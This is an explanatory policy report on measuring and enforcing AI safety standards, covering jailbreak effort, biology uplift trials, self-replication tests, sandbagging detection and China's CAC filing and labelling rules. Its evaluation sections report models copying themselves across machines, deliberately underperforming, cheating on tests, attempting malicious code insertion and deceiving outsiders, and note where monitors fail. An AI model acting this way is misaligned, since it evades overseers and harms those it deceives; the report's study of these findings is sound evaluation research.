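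Both models would easily clear a 90% pass mark. Yet if attempts were independent, an attacker with a 1.4% chance each time would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 50 attempts. In practice attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and companies can suspend attackers' accounts.

Another approach is to measure how much effort it takes to get past a system's safeguards. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts took 10 minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets a model to answer many kinds of request it should refuse, in the older system and more than seven hours in the newer one. A drafter could set the pass mark as a minimum number of hours of expert work. However, the result would depend on which experts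 did the work, and the institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

A pass mark for refusals means little for models whose weights anyone can download. According to the UK AI Security Institute, users can cheaply remove the training that makes such a model refuse and switch off any additional monitoring. The only useful test for these models therefore measures what they can do without safeguards.

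### Trials of help with biology

A model can answer a forbidden question without helping anyone, since the answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. Researchers therefore run uplift trials, which compare people who have a language model with people who have only the internet.

In one comparison, the UK AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write a protocol (laboratory instructions) for a virology procedure. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times higher with a frontier model than with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute scores protocols written by models on a 10-point scale, where a score below 5 means an essential component is missing, and it has checked selected protocols in a laboratory. The threshold of 5 is close to a pass mark, but it applies to the protocol, not to the model's safety.

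A novice who has instructions from a language model may still be unable to carry them out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which novices attempted a series of real laboratory tasks. Only 4 of the 77 people with a language model completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. Among participants who stayed for the whole study, 80% of those with a model succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of the others, but this was the only task with a significant difference.

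The trial does not rule out that the models helped. The confidence interval for the main result runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. With so few successes, a trial would need at least 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate. The UK AI Security Institute also reports that novices with a language model have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, but this may be because more capable or determined people used it more.

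Computer-based tasks are less expensive to run but still slow. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, while 47 people with scientific training and programming experience did longer coding tasks, typically one each. If a standard relied on trials like these, the results would often arrive after the model's successor had come out. The laboratory trial's findings apply to models from mid-2025, and current models are considerably more capable.

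A regulator would also have to decide how much uplift is too much. Doubling a novice's chance of success from one in a million is very different from doubling it from one in twenty, but the odds ratio is about the same in both cases. None of these trials covers radiological or nuclear weapons.

### Tests of self-replication

Self-replication is easier to define, because a copy of a model either runs or does not. RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute's benchmark, divides the task into obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy on it and keeping that copy running. The institute tracks progress with 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded on these less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60%. Models did better at getting money and computing power than at installing a copy and keeping access to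 the machine.

The average is hard to convert into a risk. A model with a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages would complete all four only 13% of the time. The tasks are also simplified, and the UK AI Security Institute warns that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate itself in the real world or would try to.

Another team at Fudan University, which also helped draft GB/T 45654-2025, tested the whole sequence at once. They gave Qwen2.5-32B, a downloadable Chinese model, direct access to a second computer. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model made a working copy of itself in 70% of trials.

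Air and colleagues at Palisade Research made the task harder by requiring the model to first break into the second computer, which had one simple, deliberate security flaw and no other defences. They counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered requests. The table gives their results for eight models, with percentages that exclude runs in which the model refused.

| Model | All runs | Runs without a refusal | Working copies |
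|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 85 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 36 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (downloadable) | 124 | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (downloadable) | 59 | 48 | 16 (33%) |

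The rise from 6% to 81% in nine months is far too large to be luck, although with 36 runs the true rate for Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from about 65% to 90%. GPT-5.1 had no successes in 85 runs, but its true rate could still be as high as about 3.5%.

Whoever sets a pass mark must decide how to count refusals. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs, and its replication rate falls from 33% to 15% if those runs are counted as failures instead of being excluded. It makes sense to exclude refusals when measuring what a model can do and to include them when measuring what it does when asked. Because an assessor could report either rate from the same experiment, a standard would have to specify which one to use.

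The results overstate the danger in one respect, because the Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights and copied Qwen's instead. All the models were also following instructions, so none replicated itself without human authorisation. But in a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself three times in a row after a single instruction, across computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and each new copy broke into the next machine without human help.

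Whether models would copy themselves unprompted also matters, and the evidence is mixed. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which over half of the models tested tried to do so under operational pressure when they had access to a group of computers. The UK AI Security Institute, which tested models released up to October 2025, found no evidence of spontaneous attempts. The evaluation organisation METR examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in 2026, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents there plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" without human knowledge.

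A standard needs a single criterion, such as the "R-score" in *SOCK* (2025), which combines a model's results on five tasks to measure its overall ability to replicate itself. Someone would still have to choose the score at which a model fails, and leading developers have moved away from setting such limits. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic originally listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, downgraded it in 2024, and removed it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI now treats it as a research subject, so a high score no longer delays a release.

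### Tests of deception

Deception is the hardest of the three to test, because a deliberate wrong answer can read exactly like a mistake. One solution is to create the behaviour on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute instructed models to "sandbag", meaning to do worse on a test than they could, and checked whether it could detect the sandbagging.

The institute tested two ways to detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms. Monitors read the model's answers and written reasoning, while probes look for signs of sandbagging in its internal activity. On small models, the probes worked well at every level of difficulty, but the monitors became less accurate as tasks got harder. On a larger model that used software tools, both lost accuracy, possibly because they confused sandbagging with genuine mistakes, which are more common on difficult tasks. A regulator could hardly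 justify failing a model based on such an unreliable detector. The institute had not caught any model sandbagging spontaneously.

Models can sometimes distinguish a test from ordinary use and may then behave differently, so a good test result is weaker evidence than it appears.

Cheating is easier to count. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports on cybersecurity tests in which models had to find hidden text by a permitted route. GPT-5.4 broke the rules or took a shortcut in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%. The rates were 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. If the pass mark were 90% of runs without cheating, the two Claude models would pass and the three GPT models would fail, but the differences are small. Given sampling error alone, GPT-5.4's true rate could be between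 about 11% and 17%.

In a similar Gray Swan test for ordinary tasks, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in an average of 8.0% of runs across 25 scenarios. Neither test measures deception directly. A model that takes a forbidden shortcut and discloses it has broken a rule without misleading anyone, so a test of deception would also have to record whether the model concealed what it did.

The UK AI Security Institute reviewed 122 runs by seven models and found 19 actions outside the limits of the task, according to *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026). The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off the filters against cyber misuse, so the figures do not show how often such actions would occur in normal use. RANE's *Cyber AI Agents Demonstrate Unsanctioned Deceptive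 Activity* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also tried to deceive real people in organisations.

Those people were not the models' users, developers or evaluators. Many discussions of deception define it only in terms of these three groups. A standard that did the same would miss the incident, so drafters need to decide whether deceiving outsiders counts.

### Chinese benchmarks and missing thresholds

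In China, the most official attempt to test for such behaviour is the AI Safety Benchmark of CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry. The first version, from 2024, covered content safety, resistance to attacks and application safety. Version 2.0 added categories for frontier safety, safety in sectors such as energy and finance, and agent safety.

Concordia AI notes that the results CAICT published in 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models. The first 2026 results covered agents that run on users' own devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many had trouble refusing unsafe or malicious tasks. CAICT does not name the models in its published results, so customers cannot use the results to choose a safer model.

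Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform compares named families of models, giving each a Risk Index in four fields. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that, over the preceding year, the highest index so far had risen by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks. The indices for the GPT and Claude families stayed low throughout, while those for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models spiked early and later declined in some fields.

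In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August, a few weeks after launching version 2.0 of the platform, it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Because the rise coincided with a new version, it may partly reflect changes in the tests. Even a consistent index only ranks models by risk, so a 50% rise does not mean that an accident is 50% more likely.

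Crossing Concordia AI's threshold has no legal consequence, and companies' own rules offer regulators few alternatives. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the documents in which developers say how they will assess and limit severe risks. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many of their thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, so an assessor has nothing to compare a test score against.

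## Enforcement through registration: generative AI services in China

GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard for generative AI services, is only recommended, so a Chinese company does not break the law simply by ignoring it. But before opening a chatbot to the public, the company normally has to complete a filing with the CAC, and officials expect the application to contain the tests and lists that the standard describes. A company that leaves them out is unlikely to get a filing number, and running the service without one violates a binding regulation.

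### The Interim Measures and Article 17

That regulation is the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The order issuing the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023) is dated 10 July 2023, and the rules took effect on 15 August. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China.

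Article 17 adds two duties for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress translation, 2023). The provider must carry out a safety assessment in accordance with "relevant state provisions" and file its algorithm under the CAC's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023) describes these duties as the core regulatory requirements for generative AI products. An April 2023 draft would have required all providers to apply to the CAC for an assessment before launch.

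Article 17 does not name a standard or specify what the assessment must cover. TC260 filled this gap in February 2024 with its technical document TC260-003. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, a same-day commentary, explains why companies would follow the document even though it had no legal force. Some Chinese standards come from industry and promote good practice, while others contain provisional rules that a regulator favours, and companies widely obey the latter. TC260-003 belonged to the second group. It was the only official document with much detail on the assessments Article 17 requires, and officials could use it to judge a service.

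GB/T 45654-2025 has since taken over this role. The Standardization Administration of China states in the introduction that the standard supports filing, registration, testing and evaluation.

The procedure has also expanded well beyond what Article 17 describes. The article mentions only algorithm filing, which a company does online with three main documents. The generative AI filing is separate. A provider submits it on paper to the provincial CAC office, with a much longer set of documents, according to *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*, a guide for companies by 崔, 范 and colleagues with data up to December 2025. The guide warns that some companies complete the algorithm filing and wrongly believe they have finished.

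### Which services need a filing

崔 and colleagues advise companies that officials may apply the term "public opinion attributes" to any service that gives the public information or lets people interact, not only news sites and social media. A trial version also counts if anyone can join it.

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. This was a change from the draft. 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) write in *平衡与发展* that the change greatly reduced the burden on developers during research and reassured companies that wanted to use AI for their own work.

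Registration (登记, *dengji*) is a lighter procedure than filing (备案, *bei'an*), for public services that use an already filed model unchanged. These services typically access the model through an API, a connection that lets one program use another.

| What the company does | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Offers its own model to the public | Filing with the CAC |
| Fine-tunes another firm's filed model and offers the result to the public | Filing with the CAC |
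| Offers the public a product that calls a filed model without changing it | Registration with the local CAC office |
| Uses a model only for research or its own internal work | Neither |

A company that registers does not have to submit a safety assessment report, but it still hands in a keyword list, test questions, test accounts and proof that the model it uses is on file.

### One company's application

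A hypothetical small company in Guangzhou wants to offer a chatbot that answers tenants' questions about their leases. It downloads a Chinese foundation model that the developer has already filed, and fine-tunes it on tenancy law. Because the company has changed the model, it needs its own filing. The steps below are the ones 崔 and colleagues describe for Guangdong province, with national requirements where they apply.

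A company first contacts the provincial CAC office, which tests the chatbot and provides the application documents only if the chatbot passes. Two or three people from the product, compliance and algorithm teams attend the test, preferably with a presentation about the company and its model. Beijing has a similar system, in which a company emails a description of its model, waits its turn and must pass an on-site test before the office issues the form.

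The company then prepares six main documents:

- an application form, which covers the chatbot's purpose and users, the source and size of its training data, and whether the underlying model is on file
- a safety assessment report on the training data, the model and the safety measures
- the service agreement with users, including privacy terms
- the rules that its staff followed when they labelled training data
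- the list of keywords that it uses to block forbidden content
- the test questions for the model

The assessment report requires the company to test its own chatbot. Suppose people judge 870 out of 1,000 sampled answers acceptable. This is below the 90% pass mark, so the company trains the model further and tests it again, and 925 answers are acceptable. The chatbot also refuses 280 of the 300 sampled questions that it should refuse, five short of the standard's suggested 95%, so the company needs to correct it again.

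A company with a specialised chatbot can leave out some of the usual questions that a model should answer, such as those about Chinese history. But under the standard's reference methods, it then has to add the skipped subjects to the questions that the model should refuse. A tenancy chatbot could therefore score lower if it answers questions about the Tang dynasty.

The keyword list is the clearest example of how filing changes the status of a recommendation. The minimum of 10,000 entries is formally a recommendation, but Guangdong expects every applicant to meet it and to include at least 200 entries for each of 17 risks. The appendix to GB/T 45654-2025 suggests fewer, with a minimum of 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. The Guangzhou company could argue that a shorter list meets the standard, but it would have to do so before the office that decides whether its application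 proceeds.

This is why Concordia AI calls the recommended standards "de facto requirements". It points out that providers must submit keyword lists and test data as part of the procedure, even though the standards are formally guidance for companies' self-assessments.

The company then submits the papers with 20 test accounts, ten for safety review and ten without filters. The unfiltered accounts are needed because the 90% pass mark applies to the model's output before other software removes or changes it. Otherwise, a company could use a filter to pass with a model that would fail on its own.

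The provincial office checks the documents for completeness and consistency and tests the chatbot. It may ask for corrections, and the company then resubmits the application. If the office is satisfied, it sends the application to the central CAC, which has experts examine it, asks the industry ministry and the police for their opinions, and runs another technical test. Officials therefore do not have to rely only on the company's own scores. But the guide gives no sample size or pass mark for the official tests, so an applicant cannot tell how far above 90% it needs to score.

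If the application succeeds, the CAC issues a filing number and publishes the name of the service. The company must display the model's name and filing number prominently in the product or on its details page. The guide describes the whole process as long and allows five months before submission for preparing the data, training the model and adjusting it.

The company's duties continue after launch. Under the standard, it has to repeat its safety assessment after important updates to the model, and under the reference methods it should update its keyword list weekly. It also has to report major changes to the filing. 崔 and colleagues classify failing to report them as "false filing", alongside using forged documents, and warn that officials may treat it as a serious violation.

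Local governments also reward companies that file. Hangzhou pays up to 500,000 yuan for a filed model, and Shanghai's Xuhui district offers a company up to 5 million yuan in total for filings and registrations. Xiamen instead covers up to 30% of what customers spend on filed models. A voluntary standard thus affects which companies receive public money, as well as which services can launch.

### Building on another firm's model

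TC260-003 required any provider that built its service on a third party's foundation model to use one that was on file. Geopolitechs called the exclusion of unfiled American models "a big deal" because many Chinese start-ups were then using Llama 2, a downloadable model from Meta. If regulators enforced the rule, these companies would have to change models or give up serving the public, though they could still use unfiled models for research.

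The national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, does not include the rule. It only recommends that providers disclose which foundation model they use, and disclosure is an optional item in the assessment.

Filing practice still reflects the rule. A company can register a product only if the model it calls is on file, and the application form for a full filing includes a question about whether the company used a filed model. 崔 and colleagues list using an unfiled foreign open-source model among applicants' common mistakes, and advise companies to choose filed models first and ask suppliers for proof. The word "first" leaves some doubt about whether officials reject every unfiled model. Still, an applicant that reads only the national standard would miss one of the main things officials ask about.

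The rule also gives developers that do not serve the public directly a commercial reason to file. A developer that sells access to its model only to other companies may have no duty to file, but customers that want to build public products on the model need it to be filed.

### How many services have filed

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed a filing and 955 products had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Earlier totals come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and the guide for companies.

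| Date | Filed services | Registered products | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 | Digital Policy Alert |
| 1 November 2025 | 611 | 306 | 崔 and colleagues |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | Yicai |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

In the year ending in October 2026, the number of filed services doubled and the number of registered products tripled. In September and October, local offices registered 224 products, while the central CAC completed 133 filings. The safety of a growing share of products therefore depends on another company's assessment of the underlying model. If that assessment was poor, its mistakes affect every product that uses the model.

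Foreign companies also file, and assistants from Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo were the first foreign products on the list. Apple extended its filing for Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops, according to a 9 November 2026 headline that appears beside Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

These figures show that companies take the procedure seriously, but not how strict it is. The CAC's notice lists successful filings but not the number of applications that officials rejected or companies abandoned. Without those numbers, nobody outside the CAC can calculate how often the standard keeps a service off the market.

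### Penalties for unfiled and failing services

The Interim Measures themselves set fairly mild penalties for companies that violate them. Under Article 21, officials first apply the penalties in existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws have no applicable penalty, officials can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the violation is serious. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) explains that the final version dropped the draft's fines and permanent shutdown of services.

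App stores can act faster than regulators. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services. 解 and 赵 quote the store as saying that the apps lacked the licences they needed to operate in China. The store referred to the earlier rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese regulatory term for AI-generated or AI-altered media. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), those rules already required algorithm filing from providers whose services could influence public opinion, and from the companies that supplied their technology.

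Regulators have since published several cases. The first three in the table come from the guide by 崔 and colleagues, the Chongqing case from MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025), and the last two from Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026).

| Published | Place | Conduct | Legal ground | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Jiangsu | 50 websites and 42 apps had no filing or registration | Duty to file or register | Order to file by a deadline |
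| 2025 | Shanghai | Three websites restored AI functions they had been told to remove, without passing an assessment | Interim Measures | Formal penalty proceedings |
| 16 September 2025 | Zhejiang | A face-swapping app had no safety assessment | Duty to assess deep synthesis services | Removal of the app |
| 17 December 2025 | Chongqing | A platform lacked proper content controls and its chat function produced prohibited material | Cybersecurity rules | Investigation and administrative penalties |
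| 15 September 2026 | Sichuan | A mini-program did not label AI content and had no safety assessment | Deep synthesis, labelling and security assessment rules | Removal of the program |
| 15 September 2026 | Jiangsu | Two websites relayed users' questions to several companies' models without a safety assessment | Interim Measures and security assessment rules | Warning, and orders to correct the problem and discipline those responsible |

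Other cases are less well documented. MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations* reports penalties against four providers in Chongqing under the generative AI rules and the Cybersecurity Law. According to the law firm Merits & Tree, the CAC began a national campaign in April 2026 against the misuse of AI applications and published its first results in July.

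The CAC published the two cases from September 2026 in a batch of ten. Officials imposed fines in six cases, all concerning cybersecurity or personal data, but in neither of the AI cases. However, removal from an app store or a platform such as WeChat can do more damage than a fine to a company whose product depends on it.

The CAC did not cite GB/T 45654-2025 in either AI case. The companies had skipped the assessment, so officials could punish them under binding rules without deciding whether the models met the standard. Officials acted against the Chongqing platform over its chatbot's output, but under cybersecurity rules. The standard has its main effect earlier, when officials send an application back, and the published cases do not include those decisions.

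The sweep in Jiangsu also shows that many companies do not file until officials find them. Investigators found 92 unfiled products in that one province in the first half of 2025, when the national lists of filed and registered products had fewer than a thousand entries combined. Shanghai took 54 apps offline in a similar campaign. Jiangsu officials gave most of the companies they found a deadline instead of a penalty, so a company risked little by launching first and filing later.

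### What the procedure does not reach

A provision has little effect in a filing unless someone tests for it. The required assessment did not cover TC260's warning about deception, self-replication and weapons even before the warning was removed, so a model could receive a filing number without anyone checking whether it can copy itself or deceive an evaluator. A provider could include questions about nerve agents when it tests for the promotion of terrorism, but the standard does not require this.

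Many provisions that do have a test require only documents. For example, providers must take technical measures to reduce errors in their models' answers, but under the Standardization Administration of China's reference methods, the assessor only checks that the technical plan includes such measures, and there is no minimum accuracy. Similarly, the assessor looks for a plan and records showing that the provider searched for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. A provider with these documents passes even if its search was not good enough to find anything.

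The procedure does not cover models that companies use only internally, because Article 2 exempts work that does not serve the public. A developer can train a powerful model and use it in its own research for months without filing. This exemption makes sense for a regulation about what the public sees and reads, but a model could deceive its developers or copy itself to another computer before the company releases it, and a check before public launch would come too late to prevent that.

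The rules are less clear for services sold only to businesses. The Interim Measures treat companies that provide a service through an API as providers, but they exempt organisations that do not serve the public. A model that a bank's employees use to summarise internal documents therefore seems to be exempt. If the bank puts the same model into an app for its customers, the app probably needs a registration and the model a filing.

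Downloadable models are harder still to control, because someone who downloads a model and runs it privately does not offer a service to anyone. For models that run on users' own devices, GB/T 45654-2025 requires the provider to activate the service through official channels, check its output with tools such as keyword lists, keep safety logs and send out updates. Phone makers can do all of this. The CAC completed filings for seven services that run on phones in July and August 2026, and Yicai's *网信中国：3款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* (2026) reports three more in September, including YOYO Claw.

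But a phone maker controls the software on its devices and risks losing business if it breaks the rules, while a person with a copy of the weights can remove the keyword list. Concordia AI thinks the rules for on-device models could become relevant to open-source models that organisations run on their own machines, but says it is unclear how anyone could enforce them there.

Even for ordinary public chatbots, officials can check some requirements much more easily than others, which supports CSET's doubt that the stricter measures in the Standardization Administration of China's standard are enforceable. CSET notes that the final version added details such as procedures to keep personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has permission. An official with a test account can count bad answers but has to trust the company's records about what the model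 was trained on.

The rapid turnover of models, one of CSET's reasons for doubt, is a problem because officials test the version a company submits, while users get whatever version the company is running that day. After an important update, the standard requires only that the company repeat its own assessment. In September and October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China reported a change to the filing of only one service, although its list already had more than 1,100. Many updates may have been too small to report, but probably more than one of these services changed significantly in those two months.

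## Writing a standard into law or reissuing it as mandatory

Filing makes a recommended standard hard to avoid, but only for companies that need a filing number. A government can also turn a voluntary standard into a binding rule for everyone within its scope. Lawmakers can cite the standard in a law or regulation, which is called incorporation by reference, or the standards authority can reissue it as mandatory. China used both methods for labels on AI-generated content. The United Kingdom turned part of a voluntary code on household devices into law in 2024 and has taken some of the same steps with its AI cyber security code.

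### Dated, undated and general citation

When a law cites a standard, the standard's text becomes part of the legal duty without appearing in the law itself. A company that departs from the standard then breaks the law and faces the law's penalties. The standard's official status does not change, so a national standard can still be classed as recommended even when a regulation requires companies to follow it.

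When a standards body revises a standard, the effect depends on how the law cites it. For example, a law might require developers to test their models under a 2026 standard, and the standards body might publish a stricter edition in 2028.

| Citation | Wording in the law | What applies after the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Dated | "Standard X, 2026 edition" | The 2026 edition, until lawmakers amend the law |
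| Undated | "Standard X" | The 2028 edition |
| General | "Relevant national standards" | The 2028 edition, and any other standard that fits the description |

Standards cite each other in the same ways, with or without a date. Under a clause in China's mandatory labelling standard, GB 45438-2025, if a reference has a date, only that edition applies, and if it has none, the latest version applies with all its amendments. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates the clause in full. The labelling standard cites GB 18030-2022, on the encoding of Chinese characters, by date.

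US federal agencies have less choice. Under the Federal Register's rules, they can incorporate only the edition that the Register's director has approved, and later revisions are not included.

General citations are convenient for regulators because they never go out of date, but companies have to work out which standards they cover. The phrase "relevant state provisions" in Article 17 of China's Interim Measures is even vaguer, because it may not cover standards at all.

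Citing an older standard can also create conflicts with newer laws. TC260's 2023 draft of the basic requirements for generative AI services referred providers to "existing national standards, such as GB/T 35273" for handling personal information. As Conventus Law points out, GB/T 35273 is older than China's Personal Information Protection Law and partly inconsistent with it.

ISO and IEC call a law's citation of a standard "exclusive" if following the standard is the only way to comply, and "indicative" if it is one of several ways, as with the European Union's harmonised standards.

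### Mandatory rank under China's Standardization Law

China's current Standardization Law has been in force since 1 January 2018, according to NPC Observer. In SESEC's English version, the law has no special procedure for making a recommended standard mandatory. A ministry has to propose the mandatory standard as a new project, and the Standardization Administration checks that it serves a permitted purpose before approving the project. Provincial governments, companies and citizens may also suggest mandatory standards.

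Under Article 21, the technical requirements of all other standards must be at least as strict as those of mandatory national standards. A new mandatory standard therefore raises the minimum for recommended standards and companies' own standards.

The consequences of falling short depend on the standard's rank and on what the company has declared.

| Situation | Consequence under the Standardization Law |
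|---|---|
| A product or service does not meet a mandatory standard | The company may not sell or supply it. It faces civil liability, penalties under other laws, an entry in its credit record and, in serious cases, criminal liability |
| It does not meet a voluntary standard that the company declared | Civil liability |
| The company does not disclose which standard it follows | An order to correct this, then a public notice if it does not |
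| It does not meet a recommended standard that the company never adopted | None |

A company that adopts a recommended standard and declares that it has done so takes on a liability that a less careful competitor avoids. Making the standard mandatory removes this disadvantage, because the competitor then has to meet the same requirements.

### How China made AI labels mandatory

China required labels on AI content before it had standards explaining how to label it. The deep synthesis rules required labels, and the Interim Measures applied that requirement to generative AI services from 15 August 2023, but neither set out the technical details.

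TC260 filled this gap with a practice guide, TC260-PG-20233A. According to Digital Policy Alert's *TC 260 Practice Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023), the committee opened a consultation on 8 August 2023, closed it three days later and adopted the guide on 25 August. The guide was then only advice on how to carry out a binding duty. Inside Privacy's *Labeling of AI generated content* (2023) said it was uncertain how officials would enforce the labelling requirements against different companies.

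TC260's 2023 draft of the basic requirements cited the guide and required providers to label content as the guide described. Neither text was legally binding, but a company that ignored the guide could have had problems with its filing as a result.

Labelling went from the subject of an advisory guide to a mandatory standard in two years. The CAC published draft labelling measures in September 2024. *China released new measures for labelling AI generated and synthetic content* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that it finalised them with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator. The CAC released the final Measures together with GB 45438-2025 on 14 March 2025, and both took effect on 1 September, according to *China releases new labeling requirements for AI generated content* (Inside Privacy, 2025).

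TC260's advice changed on the way:

| Subject | Practice guide (2023) | GB 45438-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to label | Providers of generative AI services | Providers, and platforms that distribute content |
| Visible label on an image | At least 20 pixels high, or 0.3% of the screen | Text at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side |
| Visible label on a video | Same as for images | Same 5% rule, on the opening frame, for at least two seconds |
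| Hidden watermark in the content | Required for images, audio and video | Allowed but not required |
| Data in the file | Provider, time and content number | AI status, provider, distributor and a content number from each |

On an image 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high, the text must now be at least 54 pixels high, up from 20 under the guide. The drafters made hidden watermarks optional when the rules became binding. These are changes to the content itself that software can detect but people cannot see or hear. The guide had required any five seconds of an original video to contain the whole watermark. Conventus Law had called watermarking technology "relatively immature" in 2023, which may be why the drafters relaxed the requirement.

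Nearly everything that remains mandatory is easy to check. An inspector can measure a label's height, time how long it is displayed, or open a file and look for a field called "AIGC". For audio, the inspector listens for a spoken notice or for the rhythm short-long-short-short, which is "AI" in Morse code.

Article 11 of the Measures requires service providers to comply with "mandatory national standards" but does not cite GB 45438 by number, according to the translation in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). Because the citation is general, the Standardization Administration can replace the labelling standard without any change to the Measures. The Measures also impose duties unrelated to label format. Platforms must check files for hidden labels, app stores must check developers' labelling materials, and nobody may maliciously remove a label. A provider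 may supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility, but must keep records for at least six months.

In August 2025, days before the rules took effect, TC260 supplemented the mandatory standard with six more voluntary practice guides on matters such as metadata formats and the detection of AI content, as MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025) reports. Voluntary guides let TC260 update technical details quickly while the main requirements stay fixed.

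Article 13 leaves penalties to other laws, which regulators have used. In February 2026 the CAC concluded investigations into several platforms that had spread unlabelled AI content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases* (2026). In April the CAC announced action over three ByteDance products: the video editor CapCut, the image and video generator Dreamina, and Catbox, an app for creating virtual characters. Jiang (2026) reports in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* that local officials summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and imposed "strict penalties" on the staff responsible.

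The removal of a Sichuan mini-program in September 2026 shows how closely officials inspect labels. The program had no visible labels, lacked the required data in its files and let users export images without a label (HexCode, 2026, *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases*). It had also skipped its safety assessment, so labelling was only part of the reason.

The effect on the internet as a whole is harder to measure. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that a national campaign had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps. But the campaign also covered false information, impersonation and harm to children, and Xinhua gives no separate figure for missing labels.

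### The British device security code

In October 2018 the British government published a voluntary code of practice with 13 guidelines for securing consumer devices that connect to the internet, such as cameras, toys and smart speakers. ETSI, a European standards organisation for telecommunications, based a technical specification on the code in February 2019 and a full European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020.

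Parliament then passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, which lets ministers set security requirements for these devices. The first requirements took effect on 29 April 2024, five and a half years after the code. They cover only three of its 13 subjects:

- Each device must have its own password or let the user set one.
- The manufacturer must publish a way to report security flaws.
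- The manufacturer must state how long it will provide security updates.

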